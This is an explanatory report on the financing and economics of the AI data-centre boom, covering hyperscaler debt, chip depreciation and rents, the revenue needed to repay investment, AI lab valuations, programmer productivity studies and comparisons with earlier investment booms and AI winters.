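Private lenders are investment funds that lend directly to companies, often with money from insurers and pension schemes. If an AI lab such as OpenAI failed, their losses would depend on who leases the buildings they lent against. A fund would lose little if its tenant were Meta. If the building were leased directly to the lab, or to a small cloud company that rents to it, the fund would be left with the building and whatever rent a new tenant would pay.

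Anthropic's largest suppliers are richer than OpenAI's. Anthropic owes Google alone about a year of Google Cloud's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so a default would certainly hurt Google. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have other large businesses, and Anthropic has enough cash to make a default unlikely for several years.

### Falling shares and rising debt

Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on 29 October, the day after it reported its results (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026). 王 calls this the largest one-day fall since the company went public. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading that evening, despite its fastest cloud growth in nearly five years (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). Microsoft, which spent less than analysts had expected and still had cash left over, saw its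 shares rise more than 2% after its results (财联社, *微软，业绩全面超预期*, 2026).

The pattern suggests that investors were worried about cash but still had faith in demand for AI. Google Cloud's revenue had just grown 103% in a year, and Microsoft Azure's had grown 48%. The technology analyst Luke Lango likewise said that Alphabet's problem was how to pay for the expansion. However, Alphabet's search revenue had also disappointed, so we can't attribute the whole fall to spending on data centres.

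The slump then spread. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to close at 24,315, about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. On 4 December it stood at 24,187 after another day of losses. The main index of chip makers' shares fell by a quarter over October and November.

Even after these large falls, the biggest companies can still raise money. Alphabet was still worth around $3.4tn after its worst day. It had sold $12.4bn of new shares in the third quarter, and at the lower price a sale of that size would amount to less than 0.4% of the company. In June it raised $84.8bn from investors, including $10bn from Warren Buffett's old company, Berkshire Hathaway. The total was more than four times the amount OpenAI was trying to raise in the autumn.

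Bond investors have been even more willing to fund the hyperscalers, buying more than $350bn of their bonds this year. Amazon's interest bill for the third quarter was $1.7bn on long-term debt that averaged about $150bn, an annual rate of 4% to 5%. The bill has more than tripled in a year because Amazon owes so much more.

Some people inside the industry expect capital to become harder to raise. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, write that investors' capacity for risk may have reached its limit. They warn that capital will cost more at best, and that a shortage of it could restrict growth at worst. However, this is an engineering paper and includes no market data to support the warning. They propose getting more out of existing chips. In one busy hour of real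 traffic, handling short requests separately from long ones roughly halved the number of chips needed.

Official bodies began to warn about AI shares before most of this borrowing. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told Reuters that the boom could end like the dot-com crash of 2000. He thought a wider financial crisis was unlikely because companies had not relied on debt to pay for the boom. In December 2025 the Bank of England was more worried about lending. It cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5tn over five years, and that companies would fund about half of this from their own cash flow and most of the rest with debt. It warned that if AI shares then fell sharply, losses on those loans could threaten financial stability.

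Borrowing since then supports the Bank's concern more than the IMF economist's reassurance. Amazon's long-term debt has nearly tripled since the end of 2025. Alphabet's has grown almost sixfold in a year, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). Debt owed by such profitable companies is still unlikely to cause a crisis by itself. Loans to Oracle, CoreWeave and the owners of single data centres are more dangerous.

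### What the largest companies could lose

Microsoft booked $10bn from OpenAI in the third quarter, about 11% of its revenue. Its operating profit for the quarter was $45.9bn, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Without the OpenAI income, and with no savings on costs, Microsoft would still have made an operating profit of $35.9bn. It would also have had chips to rent to other customers, in a quarter when late deliveries were holding back its expansion.

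If Amazon wrote off its entire $50bn investment in OpenAI, it would lose less than two quarters of operating profit. Its interest payments are only about 6% of its operating profit, so it could take on much more debt.

The companies could also spend less. If Alphabet had gone back to its capital expenditure of a year earlier, its free cash flow in the third quarter would have been about $18bn instead of −$9.1bn. Amazon's would have risen to zero if it had cut capital expenditure by 44%. They couldn't make such cuts immediately, because they have signed contracts and have half-finished buildings to complete. But it is easier to stop buying chips than to abandon a building, and about 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure now goes on chips and other short-lived equipment; a year earlier it was half. This equipment also needs replacing sooner, so Microsoft has less time to earn its money back.

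Oracle has much less room to cut. It could close its gap with a cut of about a fifth, but its customers have already ordered the computing capacity, and Oracle has to build the data centres before most of those customers pay.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta could have paid for most of their data centres in the third quarter without borrowing or issuing shares. Their operations brought in enough to cover 73% of their combined capital expenditure, provided they made no other large investments, such as Amazon's in OpenAI. The remaining 27% came to $44.7bn. A loss of confidence among lenders would therefore slow construction without stopping it. The growth planned for 2027, when spending is supposed to reach $1.2tn, depends far more on borrowed money.

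## How much must AI earn to justify the spending?

Investors and lenders will keep paying for data centres only while they expect to get their money back with a return. Suppose a company spends K on equipment that works for n years, and its backers want a return of r a year. A payment of A that arrives in t years is worth A / (1 + r)^t today, because that smaller sum, invested now, would grow into A by then. Together, n equal yearly payments are worth

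A · (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) / r

If this equals K, the backers get exactly the return they wanted. The payments have to come out of revenue after running costs such as electricity and staff. Dividing by the cash margin m, the share of revenue left after those costs, gives the yearly revenue the equipment must bring in:

R = K · r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) / m

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740bn of capital expenditure for 2026, but not all of it is for AI. St. Amant and colleagues estimate the AI share at about 75% for these four companies and Oracle. The table uses a 10% return and a 50% cash margin.

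| Years the equipment earns money | Yearly revenue to repay $740bn | Yearly revenue to repay the AI share, $555bn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $595bn | $446bn |
| 4 | $467bn | $350bn |
| 5 | $390bn | $293bn |
| 6 | $340bn | $255bn |

Cutting the equipment's life from five years to three raises the required revenue by about half. Keeping the life at five years but raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds only 13%.

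These figures cover a single year's purchases. If the four companies spent $740bn every year on equipment that lasted five years, they would eventually have five years' worth in use and would need to earn five times $390bn, or nearly $2tn a year.

The formula also assumes that old equipment earns as much as new. If revenue from the equipment fell by 30% a year instead, the $740bn would have to bring in about $660bn in the first year, because it would bring in only $159bn in the fifth. Other simplifications make the target too high. Buildings last much longer than chips, and Meta uses AI to sell more advertising, which nobody counts as AI revenue. But a 50% margin may be too generous, because customers' payments also have to cover the labs' researchers and sales staff. With a 25% margin, the five-year figure doubles to about $780bn.

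### How long a chip earns money

In their accounts, companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life and call each year's share depreciation. Buying $60bn of chips reduces profit by $10bn a year if the company expects them to last six years, or by $20bn a year if it expects them to last three. The company pays the same cash for the chips either way, so this estimate affects its reported profit but not its free cash flow.

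In the early 2020s Alphabet and Microsoft raised the estimated life of their servers from four years to six. In 2025 Meta moved to an estimate of five and a half years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly. Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the crash of 2008, argued in November 2025 that long depreciation schedules overstate profits. He thought Nvidia's chips would be useful for only two or three years, and estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176bn between 2026 and 2028.

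But an old chip can go on earning money after a better one comes out, as long as somebody will pay more to rent it than it costs to run, so the rents of older chips are a good test of Burry's claim. Carmen Li, the founder of the price-tracking company Silicon Data, says in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents fell for all chips in 2025 and then rose by 15% to 20% in 2026. The rise included the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Oracle has also renewed contracts for old chips at higher prices.

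So far, chips have kept earning for longer than Burry expected. But old chips did well in 2026 because compute was scarce, and the decline seen in 2025 could return once supply catches up with demand. A data centre short of electricity may also scrap working chips, since newer ones do more work with the same power.

### Rising rents and unsold servers

Reports on chip rents in late 2026 seem to contradict each other. In early December, CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report, cited data from the index company Ornn showing that Nvidia's B200 rented for $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier. According to the report, a cloud company recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months at such rents. SemiAnalysis recorded a smaller rise.

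That would be far better than the formula requires. With a three-year life, each dollar of equipment has to bring in about 80 cents of revenue a year, while recovering a dollar in nine months means bringing in $1.33 a year. But nine months of rent at $8.92 an hour comes to about $59,000 only if the chip is never idle, and the calculation probably leaves out the cost of the building and the electricity.

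Other reports are gloomier. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a surplus that had built up within weeks. Brokers also told the publication that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). The newsletter writer Michael Parekh adds in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) that Anthropic was returning chips to SpaceX, and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the family that includes the B200) from $15.50 to about $11.

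Rents can fall for a few weeks and still be higher than in the summer, and SpaceX's reduced price is still above Ornn's figure for the B200. Parekh also thinks that new American curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia may make more compute available to American labs, which would add to the surplus without any fall in demand for AI. CFi.CN likewise attributes a small drop in the on-demand market to regulation. So the surplus doesn't yet show that demand for compute has peaked, though a few more months of falling rents would.

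Some chips may not be running. Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, estimated in September that more than $200bn of them were sitting in warehouses. This is one critic's estimate, but it is compatible with high chip rents, because a shortage of finished data centres keeps some chips in storage and makes the installed ones more valuable. CFi.CN also mentions a worry that chips will arrive faster than data centres can take them. If all $740bn of equipment spent the first of its five years in storage, it would have to earn $514bn a year in the remaining four, instead of $390bn.

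High chip rents also don't prove that AI pays for itself, because many of the renters are labs and start-ups spending investors' money. Nvidia has also promised up to $118bn in guarantees to support its cloud customers, which helps keep chip sales up. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), Phillips points out that chip rents rose this year while token prices fell. A company that rents chips and sells tokens therefore needs ever more use from each chip to break even, which depends on demand from token buyers.

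### Published estimates and this year's revenue

In June 2024, David Cahn of Sequoia Capital published the best-known estimate of what those buyers must pay, in *AI's $600B Question*. He started with Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips, which were expected to reach an annual rate of $150bn by the end of 2024. He doubled that to include the cost of the rest of the data centre, then doubled it again because the companies using the chips want a 50% margin, which gave $600bn a year. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $75.2bn of data-centre products in a single quarter in early 2026. At that rate, Cahn's method gives $1.2tn a year.

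Cahn assumes that each year's customers must pay for that year's chips. This is reasonable if companies keep buying at the same rate, because they then replace old equipment about as fast as it wears out. If they stopped buying, revenue over several years could cover the cost of the existing chips, and the revenue needed each year would be much lower.

In September 2025, the consultancy Bain expected demand for AI to require about $500bn of data-centre investment a year by 2030. Based on cloud companies' past ratio of investment to sales, it estimated that this would need $2tn of yearly revenue. Bain found that revenue would fall $800bn short even if companies moved all their own computing to the cloud and reinvested what AI saved them. The AI share of capital expenditure in 2026, about $555bn, is already above Bain's investment figure for 2030.

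JPMorgan's November 2025 estimate is closest to the formula above. The bank calculated that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require $650bn of revenue a year, indefinitely.

To compare these targets with actual sales, we have to count each dollar only once. If a bank pays Anthropic $1 and Anthropic pays Google 50 cents for compute, the two companies together report $1.50 of revenue, but only $1 came from outside the industry. The simplest method is to count what final customers pay and ignore what labs pay cloud companies.

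OpenAI expects $35bn of revenue in 2026. Anthropic had $33.3bn in the first nine months and will have over $50bn for the year if its sales hold steady. Their combined revenue would be $85bn to $90bn, up from less than $18bn in 2025. The 2026 total is about 15% of Cahn's original $600bn, 14% of JPMorgan's figure and under 5% of what Bain thinks the industry will need in 2030.

OpenAI and Anthropic are only part of the market, though. Google and Microsoft also sell AI products but don't report the revenue separately, and many companies rent chips to run other models. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner of $1.038tn of spending on AI software and services in 2026. Gartner defines AI spending broadly, and its total may include sales between businesses, so it could count some dollars several times. The true figure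 for 2026 is between $90bn and $1tn, probably much nearer the bottom. If everyone else together sold as much AI to final customers as the two labs, the total would be about $180bn, or three-fifths of the $293bn a year needed to repay the AI share of 2026's purchases over five years. Doubling that total would close the gap, but by then the companies would also have 2027's purchases to repay.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations require

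Peterson, of the University of Poitiers, works backwards from share prices in a paper of October 2026. He asks what revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to be worth what investors paid in the spring, when OpenAI was valued at $852bn and Anthropic at $965bn. In the simplest version of his model,

value today = Σ R_t · m_t / (1 + r)^t + R_10 · m_10 · (1 + g) / ((r − g) · (1 + r)^10)

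The sum covers the first ten years. R_t is revenue in year t, and m_t is the share of it left as free cash flow. The last term is the value today of the cash flow from all later years, which grows at a rate g. Revenue starts at $24bn for OpenAI and $47bn for Anthropic and grows by a constant percentage each year. m_t rises steadily from −10%.

In his main case, investors want a return of 15% a year, free cash flow reaches 25% of revenue, and growth after year ten is 2% a year. OpenAI then needs revenue of $1.32tn in year ten and Anthropic needs $1.47tn, which means growing 49% and 41% a year for a decade. OpenAI would by then produce $330bn of free cash a year. Its cash flows after year ten would be worth about $2.6tn in that year ($330bn × 1.02 / 0.13), or about $640bn today. Three-quarters of OpenAI's valuation therefore comes from cash it would produce after 2036.

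Peterson compares the two companies' combined revenue with three scenarios for how much final customers worldwide will spend on AI software and services in 2036.

| Return and final margin | Combined revenue needed | Share of $2tn | Share of $5tn | Share of $10tn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 25% | $2.79tn | 140% | 56% | 28% |
| 15% and 40% | $1.68tn | 84% | 34% | 17% |
| 10% and 40% | $0.73tn | 37% | 15% | 7% |

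A share above 100% is impossible. Reaching $5tn from Gartner's figure for 2026 would take growth of 17% a year, which is modest for AI. But two labs seem unlikely to keep more than half of that $5tn, because cloud companies, software firms and rival model developers are also competing for it.

Subscriptions would contribute little. If OpenAI had 200 million paying consumers (about four times the number it reported in February 2026) and 100 million business users (about eleven times), they would bring in $53bn a year at roughly current prices. In the main case, the other $1.27tn would have to come from customers who pay by the token. Peterson therefore looks at other sources of income, such as royalties on drugs that AI helps to discover. He finds that a consulting business the size of Accenture would supply only about 3% of the cash either lab needs.

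Valuations have risen since the spring. Scaling Peterson's results to early December valuations of $1.4tn for Anthropic and $1.25tn for OpenAI gives a combined requirement of about $4.1tn in the main case and $1.1tn in the easiest case.

The nearly fourfold gap between Peterson's main and easiest cases is the paper's biggest weakness. The discount rate alone accounts for much of the gap, and there is no agreed rate for companies like these. He chose the three spending totals as illustrations, not forecasts. His starting margin of −10% fits neither company. OpenAI expects its 2026 cash burn to exceed its revenue, while Anthropic's operations were already producing cash in the first half. When Peterson uses OpenAI's own projection of $278bn in losses for the first five years, the company's requirement in the main case rises from $1.32tn to $1.63tn.

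Missing these targets would not necessarily stop the labs' work. If Anthropic's revenue levelled off at $300bn, its shareholders would lose a lot of money, but the company could still pay for a great deal of research.

### Can economists test for a bubble?

Wang and Chen's May 2026 paper, subtitled *A Multi-Method Evaluation of Whether Artificial Intelligence Is in an Ongoing Financial Bubble*, proposes several tests but doesn't run any of them. Its main contribution is to explain clearly what each test could detect.

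The authors define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future cash can't justify. One test estimates an asset's fundamental value F and compares it with the price P:

excess = log P − log F

A high excess that keeps rising would suggest a bubble. A second group of tests looks for explosive price growth, in which each rise tends to produce a bigger one. Other tests measure hype in news and company statements, or check whether AI revenue covers depreciation, running costs and a return on capital. To pass the last test, $740bn of equipment with a five-year life would have to bring in revenue of $444bn in the first year and $326bn in the fifth, if running costs take half of revenue. The average is close to the $390bn in the first table.

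Each test has a serious problem. Prices may grow explosively because profits do, as Nvidia's did. Estimates of fundamental value depend on the same assumptions that differ between Peterson's cases. If Anthropic had $800bn of revenue in 2036, its spring valuation would have been far too high assuming a 15% required return and a 25% margin, and far too low assuming a 10% required return and a 40% margin.

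Based on existing evidence, Wang and Chen describe AI as a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They consider the leading chip makers well supported by actual sales, and see more danger in privately held labs, speculative data centres and small companies that add little to another company's model. This is plausible, but many of Nvidia's sales depend on spending by the labs and data centres that Wang and Chen consider riskier. The paper also predates Anthropic's prospectus, which showed much better margins than most outsiders had expected.

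### What customers get for their money

Programmers are the best-studied group of heavy AI users. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague reviews before they are added to the product.

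The company reached that point in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they gained experience. The researchers estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, based on comparisons with the developers' own earlier output and with colleagues whose AI use had not changed. The extra pull requests were larger than before, and the share that developers later had to reverse did not rise. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

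He and his colleagues think these results are closer to an upper limit than to a typical case. The company was enthusiastic about AI and let its staff use as many tokens as they liked. Gains were small in its older code, and many large companies have a lot of older code. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

AI tools can increase the amount of code developers write without increasing the amount of finished software by as much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. With all the available tools, including agents that work on their own, developers recorded 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four large app stores,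 the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps did not.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and writing code faster helps little with either task. On their estimates, even unlimited free code would raise output only a limited amount unless AI also took over the later steps. But the study leaves out most software that companies write for internal use, which may be where paying customers gain most. Quartz (2026) notes that code written today may also ship months later, so some of the missing releases could still appear.

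Developers' own impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In a METR trial reported by Quartz, developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. METR later found signs of a speed-up with newer tools but considered that evidence unreliable.

Even a 30% gain in programmers' output can justify a large AI bill. Suppose a programmer costs an employer $200,000 a year and uses $20,000 of tokens. The employer recovers the cost of the tokens if the programmer produces 10% more work of the same value. With a 30% gain, an employer that has no use for more software can still save money by producing the same amount with 23% fewer programmers. But if it keeps all its staff and nobody wants the extra software, it gets no return on the $20,000 it spends per programmer.

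Programming alone could not support the boom for long. Repaying the AI share of 2026's purchases over five years would take $293bn a year, or $20,000 a year from each of almost 15 million programmers. That is about half the world's programmers, by common estimates, and each further year of spending at the same rate would require as many again. Most of the revenue will therefore have to come from other kinds of work. Wang and Chen cite studies that found gains in writing and customer support, but also a 2025 McKinsey survey in which many companies that used AI had trouble getting beyond trial projects.

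## What followed earlier investment booms and AI funding cuts?

Investors have several times put more money into a useful technology than they could earn back from its customers. In its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, compares AI investment with the booms in canals, British railways, 1920s electrification and dotcom companies. Each of those booms began with a real breakthrough and ended with a fall in investment and a recession. AI research has also lost much of its funding twice, though the sums were tiny by today's standards.

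### Britain's railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843. Over the next five years Parliament authorised another 9,800 miles. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at £44m, or 7.3% of the country's output, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) by Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology manias. The research firm TS Lombard estimates that investment in AI and data centres will equal about 2% of American output in 2026, according to *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026).

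Nearly all the railway money came from private individuals, who paid a deposit on their shares and the rest in instalments as construction went on. After share prices peaked in July 1845, interest rates rose and the harvest was poor. But yearly spending on railways more than tripled between 1845 and 1847, because companies could keep demanding instalments and investors still expected large profits. Even a banking panic in the autumn of 1847 barely slowed construction. The boom ended in 1849, when companies slashed dividends and shareholders learned that George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, had falsified accounts. By then the main index of railway shares had fallen 64% from its peak.

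Odlyzko argues in *The Railway Mania* (2012) that fraud hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them. By the figures in his earlier paper, the new lines cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30% to 40% below forecast. Official forecasts had promised a profit of only about 7% a year in the first place. For a line that was supposed to cost £100, errors of that size have this effect:

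| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £100 | £150 |
| Yearly revenue | £11.70 | £7.60 |
| Yearly running costs | £4.70 | £3.80 |
| Yearly profit | £7.00 | £3.80 |
| Return on construction cost | 7% | 2.5% |

Odlyzko thinks investors should have seen the danger from simple arithmetic. Their plans implied that railway revenue would rise from £6m in 1845 to £60m by about 1850, or more than 10% of national output. It reached only £15m in 1852. But sceptics had given similar warnings during a smaller railway boom in the 1830s, and investors who held on through that crash eventually did well, so people took the sceptics less seriously the second time. Other economists doubt that investors were deluded, because statistical tests suggest that dividends, growth and risk explain railway share prices throughout the mania.

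Traffic took about a decade to catch up with the new track. Revenue per mile fell by over a quarter between 1845 and 1848 and did not regain its 1845 level until 1856, even before allowing for inflation. Britain's network eventually grew to about 24,000 miles, roughly the size that promoters had hoped to reach by 1851, but not until the early 1920s.

The rush also left Britain with a badly planned railway network. *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* (Odlyzko, 2016) cites the economist Mark Casson's finding that a better design could have served the country with 25% to 35% less track and cost.

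### American telecoms, 1996–2002

A 1996 law opened American telephone markets to competition just as internet use was taking off. Capital spending by listed telecom companies rose from $47bn in 1995 to $121bn in 2000, about 1.2% of American output. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes the boom to changes in technology and regulation, which also made demand very hard to forecast.

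Telecom companies borrowed far more heavily than the railways had. Their share of the high-yield (riskier) bonds issued in America rose from about 15% in 1997 to close to half in 2000. Early in the crash they owed $650bn, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*.

Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but many people in the industry believed it was doubling every 100 days. Over four years, traffic would grow 16-fold at the true rate and 25,000-fold at the rate they believed. The country's need for fibre was growing more slowly than internet traffic, because the internet used only about 10% of long-distance capacity at the end of 1997. Private business lines and voice calls used 45% each, and were growing by 40% and 10% a year respectively. At these rates, total demand would grow only fourfold in four years.

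A company could forecast demand correctly and still fail. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2023) writes that Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, planned for traffic to double each year. But it also expected rivals to struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits. The rivals got them easily, and Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. An AI lab could similarly be right about how much AI people will use and still lose its investors' money if rivals sell equally good models.

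The bust began in 2000, after American interest rates had risen for about a year. Many carriers did not yet earn enough to pay their interest, so they were in trouble as soon as lenders stopped lending. The Nasdaq Composite lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. In July 2002 WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, went bankrupt after admitting to accounting fraud. Between 2000 and 2004, American companies sold more than $30bn of international telecom infrastructure to foreign buyers for about $4bn, according to an OECD estimate on the website Caslon.

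Deseret News reported that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active in June 2001. An estimate for 2002 was 2.7%. Internet traffic kept growing after the crash, but much of the fibre may never have carried any of it. Odlyzko's impression is that carriers left a lot of the fibre from around 2000 permanently unused because better fibre came on the market, though he would like better data. They did use some of the empty conduits, the pipes that hold the cables. Carriers had often laid four conduits at a time and filled only one, so they could later push the new fibre through the other three.

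### The Lighthill report and the cuts of the 1970s

An "AI winter" is a period when AI loses funding and interest. In the 1960s most AI funding came from governments, especially from ARPA (later DARPA), the US defence department's research agency. Some researchers made very large promises. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can within twenty years.

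Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess AI research. In his 1973 report, he concluded that the field had fallen far short of what its researchers had promised. He blamed much of this on combinatorial explosion. Many programs searched through possible sequences of steps, which was manageable for toy problems, but realistic problems had far too many sequences to search. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans.

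The council then cut its support, and substantial AI research continued at only a few British universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. It's unclear how much money the field lost in total.

In 1969, the US Congress restricted defence research money to work with a direct military purpose, and ARPA became much less willing to fund open-ended research. In the mid-1970s it ended a speech-recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University worth about $3m a year. ARPA had wanted a system that people could talk to. The researchers' system could recognise about 1,000 words, as the programme required, but only in sentences that followed a rigid pattern.

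Some of the work that survived in Edinburgh was on programming with formal logic. In 1982 Japan's government based its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, on logic programming. Britain responded in 1983, ten years after Lighthill's report, with its own large computing programme, which funded AI again.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

By then companies were also buying AI in the form of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check that customers' orders included all the necessary parts, and credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies such as Symbolics sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. DARPA spent about $1bn over ten years on a programme that was supposed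 to produce a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing battles.

The Lisp-machine market, worth roughly half a billion dollars by common estimates, collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could by then run Lisp well for much less money. Symbolics, a Lisp-machine maker, had a good product and customers, but the cheaper workstations ruined it, much as open-weight models might hurt a frontier lab.

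Expert systems declined more slowly. XCON eventually had thousands of rules, which staff had to keep revising as products changed. Such systems could not learn and often failed on cases their rules didn't cover. DARPA's new managers lost confidence in AI and cut its funding deeply in the late 1980s. But companies kept using the rules that worked, often inside ordinary business software that nobody called AI.

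Before both winters, funders had been promised much more than the programs could do. Economic forces may have made the swings worse. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) presents a model in which investors race to meet demand, overshoot and then retreat, with each boom and bust generally larger than the last, though it also attributes the historical winters partly to deeper intellectual problems.

### How neural networks survived

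Neural networks, on which today's LLMs are built, had fallen out of favour even before the Lighthill report. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, funded by the US Navy, introduced the perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples. Newspapers reported that its successors would walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections could not learn some simple tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can do this, but researchers did not yet have a good way to train them. Most AI funding went to programs based on symbols and rules.

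A few people carried on, often in psychology or neuroscience. Geoffrey Hinton started a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1972, just before the report came out, and later moved to California. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that networks with several layers could be trained by backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. The US Navy's research office and a private foundation supported their group's work. DARPA also began funding neural networks at the end of the 1980s, perhaps partly because expert systems were losing favour.

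Interest in neural networks faded again in the 1990s, when simpler methods often did as well with less compute. Yann LeCun's team at AT&T's Bell Labs continued its research by building networks that read handwritten cheques. From 2004 a Canadian research institute funded a small programme that Hinton led. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a contest to identify objects in photographs. Their network's error rate was 15%, while the runner-up's was 26%. They trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, using more than a million labelled photographs that other researchers had collected from the internet.

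This history supports Marcus and Goertzel's worry that funders can neglect the right approach for decades. But neural networks survived on small grants and one practical product, and their breakthrough relied on chips whose development gamers had funded. More money in 1975 would probably have helped the theory, but it could not have bought the computing power of 2012. We also remember neural networks because they succeeded. Many other neglected ideas have stayed neglected because they don't work, so we can't infer much from this example about the chances of any particular alternative to LLMs.

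### Do bubbles leave something useful behind?

Carlota Perez, an economist of technology, argued in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* that financial bubbles usually come before a major technology is widely used. She counts five revolutions since the 1770s: early factories and canals, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and information technology. Each starts with an installation period, in which investors compete to fund the new technology, pay too much for it and build more infrastructure than anyone yet needs. This ends in a crash, and governments often write new rules in response. In the deployment period that follows, established businesses learn to use the infrastructure and the benefits spread through the economy.

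Perez treats AI as a continuation of the information-technology revolution, which she dates from the microprocessor in 1971. On that view, the dotcom boom was part of the installation period, and AI infrastructure is being built late in the cycle. So her theory doesn't clearly predict that a crash in AI shares would lead to a golden age.

William Janeway, a Cambridge economist and former venture capitalist, accepts that most bubbles waste money, but argues in *Productive Bubbles* that speculation occasionally pays for a technology that can transform the economy. No careful investor would fund such a technology, because the returns are too uncertain and distant. He adds that if investors buy shares, the losses fall mainly on them, but if banks have lent heavily, a crash can cut off credit to everybody else. Janeway (2025) has since warned that speculation in AI seems to be running ahead of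 productivity gains.

Some evidence suggests that investors can lose while society gains. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Almost all the rest went to consumers. If AI is similar, it could be worth far more to the public than to its investors. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* predicts that the AI bubble will burst and bankrupt many companies, but says the best outcome would still include lasting benefits.

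Perez's list contains only technologies that succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often booms back technologies that fail. In the late 1840s and 1850s, for example, American companies built about 10,000 miles of wooden plank roads. Promoters expected the planks to last at least eight years, but many rotted in about four, and the owners soon abandoned most of the roads. Janeway's theory allows for useless bubbles, but we can tell whether a bubble is useful only once we know whether the technology worked.

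A technology that succeeds after a bubble may not have needed the bubble. Much of Europe planned its railways centrally, and the financial historian William Quinn tells Harford that Britain's bubble left it with a very inefficient network by comparison.

The selection problem matters less for AI than it would have a few years ago, because many people already pay to use AI. It still matters a lot for human-level AI. The railway boom left Britain with useful railways, but investors had only bet on building more of a technology that already worked. A boom in LLMs will probably leave useful LLMs behind, but it may not leave a route to human-level AI.

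### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Chips lose their value much faster than railway track. British railways needed about eight years after the low point of 1848 to regain their earlier revenue per mile, while companies expect their AI chips to last only five or six years. If demand for AI took that long to catch up with supply, most of the chips would be obsolete by then. The buildings and power connections would last longer, and their owners could fill them with newer equipment, as telecom companies could with their empty conduits. But Microsoft, for example, spends most of its investment on chips and other short-lived equipment, so a crash would probably leave less usable infrastructure per dollar than the railway mania did.

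*The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper from July 2026, adds that specialised hardware makes a bust worse, because owners who need cash must all sell the same equipment at once. The paper models AI as a contest in which a few winners take most of the market, and estimates that companies are investing about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and rises to about three times if lower prices do little to increase demand.

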